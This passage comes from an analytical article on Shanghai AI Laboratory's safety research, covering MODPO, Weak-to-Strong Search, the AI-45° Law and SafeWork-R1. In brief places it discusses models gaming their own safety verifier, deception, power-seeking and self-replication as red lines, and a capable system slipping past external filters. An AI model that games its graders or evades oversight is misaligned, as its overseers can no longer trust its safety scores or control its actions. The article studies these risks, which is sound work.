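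The laboratory is not known to have replied directly to its critics. The closest thing to a reply is a note on Zhou's Tsinghua page, which describes the report by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". The note doesn't name the institutions or explain what they adopted, so it is weak evidence of influence. In July 2026 Zhou told Fan and Jiang that Chinese scholars were gaining influence in international discussions and that China's technical approach to governance combined theory with practice. Neither statement addresses the criticism that the testing is immature.

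### The framework and open weights

The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It keeps the red and yellow lines. The red lines cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

Much of version 2.0 assumes that a developer can restrict access to a model, watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers lose these powers once they release a model's weights. Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai wrote that framework as a companion to version 2.0. Its lead author, Brian Tse, chaired Qiao's panel in 2024.

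Tse and colleagues keep the lines of version 2.0 but want developers of open-weight models to act on warning signs earlier, before release, because those developers cannot count on catching misuse afterwards. They also warn that people who fine-tune a downloaded model can damage its safety training unintentionally. The laboratory's experiment with faulty medical answers suggests that a small amount of bad data might be enough. The laboratory's Intern models are open-weight, so this stricter advice applies to them.

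## Alignment methods and the AI-45° Law

Qiao has also worked on correcting the faults that safety tests find. He is the last author of two papers on alignment methods, from 2023 and 2024. Both give his affiliation as Shanghai AI Laboratory and list Yang Chao (杨超) as a co-author. Yang now leads a research group on model safety there and writes on his web page that he was a postdoctoral fellow under Qiao, so the Qiao Yu on these papers is very unlikely to be a namesake. The first author of both is Zhou Zhanhui, not the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. Developers have long since replaced the models in the two papers, but the laboratory still has to decide how to weigh one goal against another.

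### Weighing helpfulness against harmlessness

Training a model on people's comparisons of paired answers usually makes it reflect their average judgement, though people differ in how much caution they want. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which trains a range of models that weigh goals such as caution differently.

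It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the pairs themselves and needs neither a separate scoring model nor reinforcement learning. For any answer, let

g = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the starting model)

A positive g means that training has made the answer more likely. The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · [g(better) − g(worse)] )

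The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Suppose "better" means more helpful, and a second model, trained separately, gives each answer a harmlessness score r. With a weight w_help on helpfulness and w_harm on harmlessness, the MODPO loss is

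loss = −log σ( (β / w_help) · [g(better) − g(worse)] − (w_harm / w_help) · [r(better) − r(worse)] )

The first bracket is the same as in DPO, except that it is divided by w_help. The second adds the safety goal. If the more helpful answer is also safer, the subtraction makes the loss larger, and training pushes harder towards that answer. If the more helpful answer is less safe, the loss starts small, and training pushes less towards it or even favours the other answer.

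Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 1 and 4. With equal weights of 0.5, A totals 2 and B totals 2.5, so B should win. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, A wins by 2.6 to 1.6.

The loss gives the same result. Like DPO, MODPO assumes that people prefer A for helpfulness with probability σ(3 − 1), or about 88%, so the average loss is lowest when the number inside σ equals 2. At that point, β · [g(A) − g(B)] is −0.5 with equal weights, which shifts the model towards B, and +1 with the other weights, which shifts it towards A. In each case, the value equals the difference between the two totals.

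The team tested MODPO on 10,000 items from BeaverTails, a dataset that rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and on questions about Wikipedia passages. It matched or beat the alternatives. It used about a third as much computing as reinforcement learning on the weighted total, partly because developers can train the harmlessness scorer once and reuse it for every set of weights.

Someone must still choose the weights, without guidance from the mathematics. A weighted total also lets enough helpfulness offset harm, so A wins under the second set of weights with a harmlessness score of only 1. For a request about explosives, a developer would probably want a minimum harmlessness score that applies however helpful the answer is, and this loss doesn't have one.

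### Steering a large model with two small ones

MODPO requires training the model that people will use, which is expensive when the model is large. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, left the large model unchanged and guided its writing with two small ones. The small models are the same except that developers have tuned one of them on human preferences. The search works as follows:

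1. The large model writes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The two small models each give a probability for every resulting text.
3. The score of a text is the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model minus the logarithm of its probability under the untuned one.
4. The search keeps the texts with the highest scores, drops the rest and returns to step 1 until the answers are complete. It then picks the one with the highest score.

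If the search keeps two texts and generates two continuations of each, it compares four candidates in every round. Suppose the tuned model gives one candidate a probability of 0.02 and the untuned model gives it 0.01. Its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Another candidate has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.06, so its score is −0.69. The first candidate ranks higher, even though the second is more probable under the tuned model. Fluent text is probable under both small models, so subtracting the log probabilities removes most of what they share and leaves the effect of the tuning. This score is the g of the DPO loss, computed with the small models and used to guide a large one.

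A simpler method, best-of-N, has the large model write N complete answers and picks the best. Scoring partial answers instead lets the search abandon a bad beginning early. Because the large model writes every word, the answer stays close to something it might have written anyway. The small models need only the text, so the search works even on commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

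On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small models won only about 10% of the time on their own, so a weak model's preferences could improve a much stronger model. In easier tests, the team used versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to steer the sentiment and summaries of much larger models.

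The gains on AlpacaEval are modest and are in instruction following, not safety. The method also requires extra computation for every answer, whereas training is done only once.

Qiao's later alignment work includes the 2025 paper on the SPA-VL dataset, which supplies preference data, the raw material that DPO and MODPO need.

### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen presented the AI-45° Law, a proposal for the direction of the whole field, at WAIC in July 2024, according to a promotional article from China's state news agency, *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2025). Under the law, safety should improve as fast as capability over the long term. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, progress should follow a 45-degree line.

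Yang, Lu, Zhou Bowen and Wang Yingchun set out the idea in a December 2024 position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*. Qiao is not an author, so the law is evidence of the laboratory's programme and not of his own views.

The paper calls today's AI "crippled" because capability is far ahead of safety, and developers mostly look for safeguards after they have found a fault. It puts red lines in the part of the graph where capability is high and safety is low. They cover five dangers taken from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists: systems that copy or improve themselves, systems that seek power, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. Yellow lines give earlier warning. The laboratory later based the zones in its risk framework on this graph.

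To explain how safety could catch up, Yang and colleagues borrow a "ladder of causation" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Layer | Question | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | What is it? | Imitating good answers |
| Intervenable | What happens if we change something? | Training on human feedback; steering a model as it writes |
| Reflectable | What would have happened otherwise? | Models that predict the effects of their own actions |

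Both methods that Qiao helped develop appear to fit the middle layer, and the paper's discussion of that layer cites another of his works, on guiding a model's output with learned scores. The top layer was mostly an aspiration in 2024, though Yang and colleagues counted OpenAI's o1 as a basic example because it checked its reasoning against safety policies.

Under the law, development should not stay above the line for long either, because too much caution would hold back industry, according to Xinhua Silk Road. *Physical AI* (2026), an October monograph that adopts the law, allows short-term fluctuation but not one side persistently outpacing the other. This fits the Chinese government's policy of coordinating development and safety, which Zhou Bowen praised to Fan and Jiang for its consistency. Someone who thinks safety should come first whenever the two conflict would reject the symmetry,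 because a model that is safer than it needs to be is a much smaller problem than one that is not safe enough.

### A line without units

Even someone who accepts the aim could object that safety and capability have no common scale. An angle of 45 degrees means one unit of safety for each unit of capability, but Yang and colleagues define neither unit, so the line is a policy aim and not a measurement. If a new model gains 10 points on a capability test and 10 on a safety test, it has moved at 45 degrees on a graph of the two scores. If a harder safety test shows a gain of only 5 points for the same model, the angle falls to about 27 degrees, though the model has not changed.

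Yang and colleagues partly concede this. They call the law a guiding principle, allow some deviation from the line and leave empirical validation to later work. *R²AI* (2025) attempts a measurement, plotting safety scores against capability scores for leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The capability scores are much higher, but that doesn't necessarily show that safety lags behind capability, since the safety tests may have been harder. *R²AI* also reports that the gap is widening. That is more informative if the tests stay the same, because a trend depends less on how hard each test was.

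A better reply is to drop the common scale. Zhou's Tsinghua page says the law guided Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 frontier risk tests, which sort models into green, yellow and red zones separately for each danger. A developer can then ask whether the safeguards against cyberattacks are good enough for a model with a given skill at hacking, without putting both on one scale. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but it would work just as well without the 45-degree line.

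### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

In July 2025 the laboratory released a model that it presented as a demonstration of the law. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight Alibaba model that handles text and images, to be both safer and more capable.

Most of the training was reinforcement learning, and the team built three verifiers to grade the answers. The safety verifier was trained on answers that people had sorted into six classes. One class is unnecessary refusal, so a model can't get full marks by refusing everything. The value verifier judges whether an answer respects ethical norms, and was trained on about 80,000 examples in more than 70 kinds of situation. The knowledge verifier marks down guesses, even correct ones. To find guesses, the team asked models the same question repeatedly and checked whether the answers agreed.

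Training then had four stages:

1. The model imitated long, step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by stronger models.
2. Reinforcement learning improved general ability, and then safety, values and general ability together. The team chose this order because models tended to forget safety training when harder reasoning tasks followed it.
3. A further round rewarded shorter reasoning on general tasks. The team had found that a model's reasoning was often less safe than its final answer, and in its tests the training for shorter reasoning also raised safety scores.
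4. The model learned to search the web and to report how confident it was in its answers.

The second stage has the same problem as MODPO. Its reward is a weighted sum of scores for attention to the image, helpfulness, format and task performance, and the team set the weights by hand so that no single score would dominate.

The fourth stage comes closer to having a minimum, which MODPO lacks. The team set a target of 0.9 for reliability, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its correctness. When the model fell short, the training automatically gave reliability more weight. Across four search benchmarks, the share of confident but wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 43%.

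SafeWork-R1 can also use guidance while generating text. A small module weights safety, values and knowledge according to the user's request. Three scoring models then rate possible continuations, and the system keeps the one with the best weighted score. On the team's own test set, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. The report cites *Weak-to-Strong Search* for the general approach and, for the scoring models, a related paper that Qiao co-wrote.

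Qiao's visible connection to the project is through earlier papers that the team drew on, including these two and the one that introduced MM-SafetyBench, which the team used as a safety test. The contribution statement does not name Qiao. It lists Zhou Bowen as scientific director, Lu Chaochao as overall technical lead, Shao Jing and Wang Yingchun as co-leads, Yang Chao as a sub-team leader, and Zhou Zhanhui as a contributor.

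### Safer, with one clear cost

The report gives an average gain over the Qwen model of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on general ones. These are probably averages of relative gains, since the average score across the four main safety tests rose by 25.8 points, from 63.4 to 89.2. A low starting score makes a relative gain look large, as on SIUO, where the score rose from 38.2 to 90.5, a relative gain of 137%.

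| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful questions with pictures | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | Requests whose safety depends on the picture | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | Harmless-looking inputs that call for a careful answer | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES | Values, in adversarial Chinese prompts | 39.1 | 65.3 |
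| OlympiadBench | Competition mathematics and science | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The XSTest result is good evidence that SafeWork-R1 isn't just refusing more often. But the 11.4-point drop on IF-Eval is a real loss, though the report calls it "no significant drop". It is hard to see in the averages because large gains elsewhere offset it.

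The laboratory's own researchers helped create some of the safety benchmarks. Qiao and Yang co-wrote MM-SafetyBench, and Teng Yan, one of SafeWork-R1's core leads, co-wrote FLAMES. The team also matched the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to those in the evaluation benchmarks, which would tend to raise the scores. But the improvement isn't limited to the laboratory's own tests. The model gained 21.6 points on MM-SafetyBench and 21.0 on MSSBench, which outside researchers made.

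The results on deliberate attacks are less convincing. The report gives SafeWork-R1 a harmless response rate of 90.2% in attacks over several turns of conversation, compared with 60.6% for the Qwen model and 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the team scored the responses with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. A model can learn to get higher scores from a verifier without becoming safer to the same degree. When the team read some of the conversations, it found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as seriously harmful.

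The team applied the same approach to other models, including the laboratory's InternVL3-78B. That model's score on MM-SafetyBench rose from 71.0 to 88.6, and it improved slightly on most general tests. The results also make some safety scores for an Intern model public, though not for the dangers covered in the frontier risk reports.

SafeWork-R1 shows that safety and general ability can improve together in one model, which is useful because developers often treat them as competing goals. It doesn't show that they improved at the same rate. The average on the main safety tests rose by 25.8 points and the average on five reasoning tests by 7.7, an angle of about 73 degrees when safety is plotted against ability. A defender of the law could reply that a model far below the line has to improve faster in safety than in ability to reach it, but nobody can check this without knowing where the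 line is.

### Safety after the model is built

Zhou Bowen argued in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator, that the country must stop treating AI safety as an afterthought, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (5 June 2026). He complained that companies build their models first and add guardrails later.

He gave Fan and Jiang a reason for urgency the following month. He said AI is risky as a tool because the same skills can attack a network or repair it. It may also become risky as a thinking agent, like a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but could turn on people once grown. If that is right, a filter around a finished model offers weak protection, because a capable enough system might find a way past it.

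SafeWork-R1 only partly follows this advice. Its safety training goes beyond an external filter by changing the model itself. But the team started with a finished Alibaba model and improved its general ability before turning to safety, because safety training that came too early did not last. Building safety in from the start would mean choosing the original training data with safety in mind and testing the model throughout, which the team did not attempt. The laboratory trains large general models of its own and could do both, but its report on Intern-S2-Preview, published two months after Zhou's article, has no safety evaluation.
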